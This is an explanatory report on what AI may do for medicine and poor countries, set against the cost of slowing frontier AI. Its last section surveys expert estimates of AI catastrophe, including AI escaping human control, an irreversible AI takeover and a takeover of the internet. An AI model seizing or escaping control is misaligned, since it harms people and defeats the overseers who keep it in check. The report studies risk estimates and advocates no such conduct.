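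Javorsky's better argument, which is close to Pierson's, is that biology, unlike mathematics, has no known rules from which a computer can work. Amodei agrees that experiments, poor data and the complexity of living things will slow AI down at first. Unlike Javorsky, he expects AI to get around much of this by inventing better ways to measure.

### A randomized trial of mammograms

Some of the best evidence for AI in medicine comes from narrow systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomized trials.

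In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women either to this standard reading or to reading with the help of Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a neural network for mammograms. Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

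*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI, compared with 5.0 without it. That is one more cancer for about every 700 women. Radiologists using AI also had 44 percent less reading to do, and false alarms did not rise significantly. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

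Finding more cancers helps only if the women then live longer or need milder treatment, and some small tumours would never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers found were invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests finding them early was worthwhile.

Interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, are a better guide. They make up around 30 percent of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Women in the AI group had 12 percent fewer of them. This difference could be due to chance, and the researchers designed the comparison to test whether AI was no worse.

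None of these results measures survival. In older randomized trials, however, mammography screening reduced deaths from breast cancer, so catching more tumours early probably saves some lives, though how many is unknown.

Better software may not add much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI and a newer one on past mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 45.0 percent of the examinations that preceded interval cancers, and the newer one to 44.5 percent. The researchers suspect that AI's accuracy on its own may be near a plateau, and that hospitals now have more to gain from working out how best to combine it with radiologists.

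### Drugs found with AI

Rentosertib has one of the best claims to be an AI drug. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with a high death rate. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to block, TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. The developers' own paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing the drug candidate. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years. Insilico's software covers a single field, so it counts as narrow AI.

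*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the first trial in patients, in which researchers in China randomly assigned 71 adults to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. One measure was how much air each patient could breathe out after a full breath. The medical news site AJMC reports that this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 on the placebo. A change of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to a patient.

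With only about 18 patients in each group, those averages are very uncertain. The plausible range is a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres on the highest dose, and anything from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 on the placebo. A rough calculation from these ranges gives a difference between the groups of 119 millilitres, give or take about 130, so chance could explain all of it. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea. The trial was also far too short and too small to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

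In July 2026, Insilico Medicine announced the start of a phase 3 trial that should provide a better answer. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will receive a year of treatment or a placebo, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists the main results as due in October 2029.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to reaching patients. In two large trials, about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. In another trial, it cleared the skin completely in 35 percent of patients, compared with 14 percent on the rival pill Sotyktu. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027.

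AI was only partly responsible for the discovery of the drug zasocitinib. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with simulations of molecular physics and targeted a protein that scientists already knew about. The company's head of research has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

AIAIAI.FYI reports that, as of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval, and some had already failed. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) cites Verge Genomics' drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, which got no further than an early trial. She adds that AI drugs have so far done better than others in phase 1, but that this advantage might not last into later phases.

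The evidence on general models is still far from clinical practice, since the enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found has no known medical use. AI's medical results so far have therefore come mostly from narrow systems, while Amodei's forecast depends on general ones.

### From target to patient

Drug developers first look for a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and then for a molecule that acts on it. They try the molecule on cells and animals before giving it to people. The table combines the three to five years for discovery with the FDA's rough figures for trials, as quoted on AIAIAI.FYI.

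| Stage | People in the trial | Usual length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a drug candidate | – | 3–5 years | – |
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2: signs of benefit, side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3: comparison with the alternative | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

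A regulator then reviews the results. For zasocitinib, this review should take about six months under a faster procedure. Including animal tests and the gaps between stages, the whole path can take up to 15 years. About 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases.

Suppose a drug needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials and review. If AI eliminated the discovery stage, the total would fall from 12 years to eight. If discovery took 18 months, as it did for rentosertib, the total would be nine and a half years.

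Faster discovery alone might not lead to more drugs. Suppose companies can afford to start trials of 100 candidates a year (an invented number) and seven succeed. If AI found candidates instantly, companies could still afford to test only 100 a year. The candidates would be newer, but seven would still succeed.

If AI chose candidates so well that 14 in 100 succeeded, patients would still get seven new drugs a year for the first eight years, because the new candidates would be in trials. After that they would get 14 a year, for a total of 224 over 20 years instead of 140.

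For people with one particular disease, the higher success rate can matter even more. If ten candidates for that disease enter trials, the chance that at least one works rises from 52 percent to 78. (This assumes that each succeeds or fails independently. Ten drugs aimed at the same mistaken target would all fail together.)

How much medicine gains depends on which trial phase AI improves. AI drugs have so far done better in phase 1, which most drugs pass anyway. If every candidate passed phase 1, about 10 in 100 would get through all three phases. To reach 14 in 100, AI would have to double the pass rate in phase 2, where doctors find out whether blocking the chosen protein helps patients. That requires a better understanding of disease as well as better chemistry. Rentosertib is an interesting test of this because AI also picked its target.

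### Whether trials can be much shorter

Amodei's forecast covers the decade after powerful AI arrives. If trials and review still take eight years, a drug must enter trials within the first two years to reach patients in that decade, which leaves no time to learn from a failed trial and run another. His forecast therefore depends on much faster trials, and he thinks a year per drug is realistic.

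Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it helps. If a drug's effect were twice as large, a trial would need only about a quarter as many patients to detect it. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works. They approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He also hopes AI will produce animal tests, cell tests or simulations that better predict a drug's effects in people, so that fewer trials fail.

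COVID-19 was an unusually favourable case, though, because so many people were catching the virus that researchers had enough infections among the volunteers within months. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy 50-year-olds would have to wait many years for enough of the untreated group to fall ill.

A powerful drug also needs careful safety checks. However well it works, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Some harms appear only after years of use.

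Much of the time Rentosertib's phase 3 trial takes has little to do with biology. Each patient takes the drug for one year, but the main results come about three years after the first dose. Much of the difference is presumably spent finding patients and waiting for the last ones to finish. More hospitals and simpler paperwork could shorten that without any new AI. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico has already saved time by skipping the usual larger phase 2 trial and going straight to phase 3 in China. The company now has to risk a much bigger trial on the uncertain results from 71 patients.

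Amodei is probably right about drugs that work very well and very quickly. His case is weaker for ageing, which matters most to Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence early. He acknowledges that ageing takes decades and that researchers would need a reliable biological marker that they could measure in months and that predicts how long people will live. Researchers would have to follow people for a long time to confirm that a marker predicts lifespan, unless existing records happen to contain the answer.

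### What a slower frontier would delay

A one- or two-year slowdown in training more capable general models would leave existing AI in use. Swedish radiologists could keep reading mammograms with Transpara, and hospitals elsewhere could adopt it. The slowdown also wouldn't delay drugs already in trials. The FDA would still decide on zasocitinib in March 2027, and rentosertib's results would still be due in 2029. GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines says it refined with AI, is in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each, and their main results would still be due in late 2028 or early 2029.

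Small companies and universities could keep building narrow systems if the rules covered only the most capable general models. Javorsky says such groups develop the tools that now predict drug toxicity, design new molecules, and help surgeons check that they have removed a whole tumour. Scientists could also keep finding new uses for today's general models. Restrictions on who may use those models could affect scientists more than a delay to the next model, as cancer researchers found when Anthropic blocked most biology questions in Fable 5.

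The slowdown would delay powerful AI and whatever only powerful AI can do. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2028 and Amodei's forecast is right, the century of progress he predicts would be complete between 2033 and 2038. A two-year slowdown would push that back to between 2035 and 2040, and many people would die in those two years of diseases that doctors could otherwise have cured.

The loss is much smaller if trials stay slow and better models mainly improve the choice of candidates. In the example with 100 trial places a year, suppose only the next generation of models can double the success rate, and it arrives two years late. Patients then get 210 new drugs over 20 years instead of 224, and the shortfall begins only after the eighth year. Paying for 10 percent more trial places from the start would make up for it. But governments could pay for those places without slowing AI,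 and then patients would have the extra 14 drugs as well.

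## How much AI does for poor people

New drugs would help the poorest people, but many of these people still lack the vaccines, antibiotics and midwives that richer people had decades ago. According to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026), an estimated 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, 2.3 million of them in the first month of life. Children under five account for about one in thirteen of the 62 million deaths each year.

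Cheap, proven measures such as vaccines and skilled care at birth could prevent most deaths of children under five. WHO gives no exact share, but more than half would be at least 2.5 million children a year. Malaria kills about 440,000 children a year between the ages of one month and five years, or 17 percent of all deaths in that age group, although a bed net costs only a few dollars. The main infectious diseases cause 54 percent of under-five deaths in sub-Saharan Africa and 9 percent in Europe and North America.

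When a child dies because a clinic has run out of malaria drugs, the death counts as a harm of slowing AI only if better AI would have got the drugs there or made them unnecessary.

Progress in reducing child deaths has slowed by more than 60 percent since 2015. UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026) lists 60 countries that risk missing the UN's 2030 target. These countries are home to 42 percent of the world's young children.

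Poverty has stopped falling too. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people, one in ten, who live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. That share has not changed since 2019. The UN's *No poverty* (2026) gives 826 million. Such totals change as new surveys come in. In September the World Bank (2026) lowered its estimate for 2024 by 22.5 million people, mostly because of new data from South Asia.

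The trend is more worrying than the total. The World Bank's *Extreme Poverty* projects that if countries stay on their current paths, the poverty rate will rise to about 15 percent by 2050, adding more than 600 million poor people. Opponents of delay can fairly argue that poverty may get worse without a new source of growth.

### Tools and growth

AI could help poor people through tools that they, their clinics and their schools use, or by making whole economies grow faster. The tools can run on existing models, but growth on the scale that AI companies hope for would need the "powerful AI" that Amodei forecasts.

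In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hopes that within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, people in developing countries could be healthier than people in rich countries are today. His "dream scenario" for their economies is growth of 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, an economy grows to two and a half times its original size in five years and six times in ten. By comparison, China grew at about 10 percent a year in its best decades.

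Amodei is less confident that AI will help poor people than that it will advance biology. More intelligence can help researchers invent more, but corruption and other human constraints also hold economies back, and he is not sure that intelligence can remove them. He says his dream scenario for developing countries won't happen by default.

There is no way to test that forecast yet. Researchers have tested some of the tools.

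### A second opinion for four cents

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. A program called AI Consult sends the clinicians' notes to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, and shows a green, yellow or red light. Clinicians may ignore a yellow warning but must read and acknowledge a red one before continuing.

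Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and thought he had a cold. The tool then displayed a yellow warning to check his heart. She heard signs of a defect, which a specialist confirmed, and she says she would otherwise have sent him home.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one avoided in every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors where clinicians had the tool. But in follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could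 be due to chance. The researchers included staff of Penda and OpenAI.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at the same clinics. The researchers gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, chosen at random, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment failures, such as a death or symptoms that did not clear up, over the next 14 days.

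Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The AI group did slightly worse before the adjustment and better after it, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly over the clinics, and this reversal is a good reason not to rely on the 23 percent estimate.

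The tool might prevent as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients, or it might cause one extra, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is quite possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because so few primary care patients get seriously worse.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found better diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in the AI group. They also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and rated 92 percent as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. The experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified, so a good part of the tool's value may have gone unused.

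Better advice also can't make up for a lack of treatment after the consultation. Fewer than a quarter of adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment, whether or not their clinicians had help from AI. Njeri's patient needed a specialist, medicines and perhaps an operation, all of which are much harder to find outside Nairobi.

Agweyu and colleagues give some reasons to expect larger benefits elsewhere. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so there was less to improve than in an ordinary rural clinic. Newer models are also better than GPT-4o. The researchers cite an estimate that, in poorer countries, 60 percent of deaths that good care could have prevented occur among people who had already reached the health system. Some of those patients might have received better care from a well-advised clinician.

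### Tutors in Benin City

The most striking result in education comes from a trial in Nigeria, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). Students of about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City were invited to an after-school English programme, and participants were randomly selected from those interested. They could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in 2024. They worked in pairs on a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, while a teacher kept them on task.

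Their English scores ended up 0.24 standard deviations above those of the other students, a gain that would lift a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work. The researchers equate the overall gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a comparison that looks impressive partly because students in such schools normally learn little in a year.

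Two things weaken the result. Only 759 of the 1,328 students in the draw took the final test, with 64 percent of the chosen students taking it and 50 percent of the rest. The researchers found that the missing tests could not explain all of the gain, even on cautious assumptions. Much of the effect also comes from one large school, without which the gain on the whole test falls from 0.31 standard deviations to 0.16.

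The comparison also does not isolate the chatbot's effect, because students in the programme got about 13 extra hours of supervised English and the others got none. In the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, three of the researchers acknowledge this but argue that the chatbot was central to the gains, since other tutoring programmes in the region tend to achieve much less. They don't know whether the gains last.

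De Simone and colleagues also project that a full school year would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. By their own conversion, that would equal six to fourteen years of ordinary schooling in a single year, which is very hard to believe.

A longer trial in a richer country found much smaller gains. *One Click Away* describes two years of AI tutoring in mathematics at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year. They used the tutor during existing remedial sessions, so it added no teaching time. American students also have better alternatives than students in Benin City, and a tutor should help most where teachers are scarce. Still, the Tennessee trial is the better guide to how much students gain once the novelty has worn off.

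Other results vary with how students use the chatbot. De Simone and colleagues cite a study in Ghana in which students who used a phone-based maths tutor for an hour a week improved by 0.36 standard deviations more than students who didn't. They also cite a study in Turkey, where a chatbot could harm learning if students relied on it for answers.

### Shops and farms

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those with weaker businesses did about 8 percent worse.

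Similarly, in Benin City, students from better-off homes and those with higher earlier marks gained most, although the others gained too. This is not surprising, since asking a good question and recognising a bad answer both take some knowledge. A tool can therefore raise average results while doing the least for the poor people it was meant to help.

In 2025, India's government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, who have to decide what to plant, and when, before the rain comes. Fiona Burlig and colleagues had already found, in a randomised trial across 250 Indian villages, that farmers changed their planting in response to early monsoon forecasts. That trial used an older forecasting method, so it suggests that farmers act on good forecasts but doesn't measure what AI adds.

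### Electricity, staff and medicines

The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) makes a claim much like Amodei's, that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. But the bank's forecast depends on governments closing gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions, not on powerful AI. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, says these countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit.

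Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet connection. The Nigerian trial took place only in schools with computer labs, and even there the power and the connection often failed. The World Bank's *Investing in people, creating opportunities* cites household surveys from dozens of countries showing that the poorest people still have no access to digital tools.

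The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. Someone still has to adapt these tools to local languages, diseases and the drugs that clinics stock. They remove some obstacles, but they do not help when a health worker gets the right answer and the clinic has no medicine.

Sub-Saharan Africa also has few doctors, about 0.3 per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. This shortage is the main reason to want medical AI there, but it is also an obstacle, because a tool that checks a clinician's notes is useless without a clinician, and one that finds more illness makes more work for the few clinicians who can treat it.

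The largest attempt to spread such tools is Horizon 1000, which Gates introduced in January 2026 in *A big announcement on AI in Africa*. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI are committing $50 million in funding, technology and support, and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The Gates Foundation also paid for the randomised trial at Penda.

Getting an AI tool into a clinic does not mean it will cure patients, as that trial showed. But Horizon 1000 could provide the evidence that the Penda trial was too small to provide. Each of Penda's clinics sees about 60 patients a day. A thousand clinics a tenth as busy would see 139,000 patients in just over three weeks. The organisers would need to stagger the tool's introduction across clinics in random order. They would also need to follow more than 139,000 patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar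 results, but both steps should be quite feasible.

Meanwhile, aid for ordinary care is shrinking. The UN reports that grants aimed at reducing poverty fell by 8.7 percent between 2023 and 2024, to $19.1 billion. Aid for basic health care fell by $1.5 billion, which is thirty times the total commitment to Horizon 1000.

### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that the best malaria programmes save a life for around $5,000. The trial of AI Consult did not show that it saves lives, so nobody can calculate a comparable figure for it, but one can still ask how well it would have to work to match the malaria programmes.

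The model itself cost 4 cents per patient. Six of the 9,691 patients died during the trial, or about one in 1,600. The table shows how many visits $5,000 would cover at each price, how many of those patients would be expected to die at the trial's death rate, and what share of those deaths the tool would have to prevent to match a malaria programme. Only the 4-cent price is real; the others are invented to allow for computers, power, records and training.

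| Cost per visit | Visits for $5,000 | Expected deaths | Share the tool must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | 125,000 | 77 | 1 in 77 |
| 50 cents | 10,000 | 6 | 1 in 6 |
| $2 | 2,500 | 1.5 | 2 in 3 |

At 4 cents the tool is a bargain even if it hardly ever saves anyone. At $2 it would have to work wonders. A clinic that already has computers and electronic records, like Penda's, is therefore a very different proposition from one that has to buy them. (The tool may also pay for itself in other ways. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, more than the model cost.)

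In education, De Simone and colleagues calculate directly that the Nigerian programme produced 3.2 years' worth of ordinary learning per $100, which implies a cost of about $50 to $60 per student. They rank it among the most cost-effective programmes ever measured in poorer countries. If the true gain were half as large, as it was when the one big school was excluded, the figure would be 1.6 years per $100, which is still a good result. The programme would look much worse if the gains faded within a year, and nobody has yet checked whether they do.

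### Growth that might pass poor people by

Faster economic growth could do far more than any of these tools. Someone who lives on $2 a day needs a 50 percent rise in income to reach the $3 line. That takes about 20 years at 2 percent annual growth and just over two years at Amodei's 20 percent. If powerful AI brought such growth to the poorest countries, each year of delay would keep hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty a year longer.

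Any growth that AI brings has to reach poor people before it can help them. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, global consumption has risen by 70 percent since 1990, while people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement. That comparison slightly understates what growth has done, because people whose incomes rise enough leave the group, as hundreds of millions did in China and India. But those who remain increasingly live in places that growth has missed. By 2030, 87 percent of the extreme poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in countries affected by conflict or state weakness, or both.

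The world is already rich enough to help people below the poverty line. If we assume, for illustration, that they fall short of the line by an average of $1 a day, closing the gap would take about $300 billion a year, well under 1 percent of what the world produces. Donor countries give 0.02 percent of their national income in grants aimed at poverty. AI could make those countries several times richer without increasing the share they give.

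Powerful AI might even hurt poor people. The World Bank notes that nearly all poor households own one productive asset, their ability to work, and it estimates that raising poor workers' earnings to those of comparable workers who aren't poor could cut poverty by nearly half. AI raises those earnings if it helps farmers grow more, but lowers them if it does the farmers' work for less. As AI becomes more capable, poor people's prospects depend more on who owns it and how governments share the proceeds.

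Today's generative AI threatens a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries than in rich ones. The World Bank estimates that 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation, against 14.2 percent in rich countries. It expects AI to make workers substantially more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7 percent in rich ones. For each job at risk, poorer countries therefore have more than three that AI could improve, while rich countries have little more than one. These estimates describe what could happen to jobs, and they cover generative AI, not a system that can do nearly everything people do.

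The average also obscures the jobs that matter most for helping poor countries catch up with rich ones. The Philippines employs well over a million people in call centres and back offices, largely for foreign companies, and they do the kind of work chatbots do best. South Korea, China and Vietnam all grew by selling goods made with cheap labour to richer countries. If AI and robots make cheap labour less of an advantage, countries that have not yet grown this way will find it harder to do so, even if they lose few existing jobs.

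In *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), the United Nations Development Programme warns that AI could reverse decades of progress in narrowing the gap between poorer and richer countries in income, health and education, because countries with good infrastructure, skilled workers and capable governments will gain first and most. The World Bank is more hopeful but gives the same warning. Poor people could still become better off as the gap widened, since a country can grow while others grow faster, but they would have less say over a technology whose dangers they share.

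### What a better model would add

A slowdown would leave in use the models tested in the clinic and classroom trials, which are now at least two generations old. It also wouldn't stop anyone from connecting a school or stocking a clinic. Penda made progress with simple software before it used any AI. It built reminders from fixed decision trees into its medical records, and within a year, along with other improvements to care, its clinicians' adherence to national guidelines rose from 40 percent to over 90 percent.

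Better models would still help. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations useful about half the time, and a newer model should do better. Progress on the most advanced models also tends to make small models cheaper and more capable, since developers often train small models on the output of large ones. A health worker who speaks only Kinyarwanda and owns a basic phone may gain more from this than a programmer in California. But developers already have many recent models to learn from, so a pause of a year or two would only partly slow this improvement.

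The gains that depend on more capable AI are very fast growth and new medicine that is easy to deliver. Smallpox vaccine worked even in countries with hardly any clinics, because one dose protected people for years and health workers could carry it from village to village. A malaria vaccine that was as long-lasting and easy to carry would avoid many of the obstacles that stop a chatbot from helping. If powerful AI would produce one, and it reached every child at once, a two-year delay could lead to the deaths of up to about 880,000 young children. Bed nets and existing drugs could save many of these children in the meantime, but only if somebody pays for them, and health aid is falling.

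## How likely catastrophe is, and how well anyone can know

A two-year delay in AI development that led to the deaths of 880,000 children would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about a hundredth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure a change that small, and informed people disagree about whether the total risk is below 1 percent or above 50 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

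### What such a number means

Any estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from superintelligence is a judgement. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no cases to count. A researcher who puts the probability at 10 percent would be about as surprised by a catastrophe as by drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

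People in the industry call the probability of an AI catastrophe p(doom). As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, there is no scientific way to determine it, and "doom" means extinction to some people and something less to others.

The date and the condition matter as much as the event. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2036. If that happens, she sees a 30 percent chance that people quickly and permanently lose control of it, and if they do, a one-in-three chance that everyone soon dies. (All these figures are invented.) She could honestly give any of four answers:

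| Event | If someone builds superintelligence by 2036 | By 2036, whether or not anyone builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control | 30 percent | 15 percent |
| Extinction | 10 percent | 5 percent |

The highest answer is six times the lowest, although her beliefs are the same throughout.

### Asking AI researchers

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and described the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some of the researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question. The mean is much higher because a minority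 gave very large numbers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, on another question in the survey, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI that outperforms people at every task is developed.

People who know how to build AI don't necessarily know how dangerous it will become. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. But people who have studied those ideas often did so because they were already worried. Survey results therefore depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field of existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Before the Harvard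 event began, its audience gave a median of about 50 percent in answer to a slightly altered version of Grace's question.

### Panels of forecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events a year or two ahead, explained their forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave about 2 percent, and neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

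The superforecasters' track record on short-term questions is a reason to take them seriously, but it is weak evidence of their skill at predicting unprecedented events decades away. The experts had no track record on extinction either.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tournament's figure for extinction alone was only about 3 percent. For their own study, in late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years.

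These figures sound far more alarming than the tournament's, but a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears would qualify through its financial losses even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated, meaning nobody has checked that events given a 20 percent chance happen about a fifth of the time.

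The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses the same event as the tournament, AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, and gives separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In May and June 2026, its experts considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Their median estimate of the chance that the event happens by 2100 was 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one. By 2050, it was 1 percent and 5 percent.

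Forecasters can at least check their predictions about AI's abilities, and experts have often expected slower progress than occurred. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys a year apart. In 2025, a quarter of another expert panel gave AI no more than about a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026.

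If the rapid scenario is more likely than experts thought, they should probably raise their overall estimates of the chance of catastrophe. But a forecaster who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics may still be right that people can control a very capable AI.

### More than 10 percent, and 75 percent

On 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers the risk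 from existing models low.

Hubinger's post specifies an event and a date but no conditions, so his figure allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence by 2036. His estimate if somebody does is presumably higher. Maxwell's summary adds "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post. Even in the rapid scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a much smaller disaster half the probability in Hubinger's estimate, over a period more than twice as long.

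The 75 percent figure from the AI Futures Project is more conditional. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during the 18 months of full-speed development that Gan models. Lifland and colleagues use the number "for the sake of example", as one outside assessors might reach, and say they are highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. With a cap on risk, the example figure falls to about 40 percent. Gan notes that in 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent.

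The table sets these estimates side by side.

| Source | Event | By when | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | None | 5% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | None | About 2% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Same | 2100 | None | 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Same | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | 2% or 10% |
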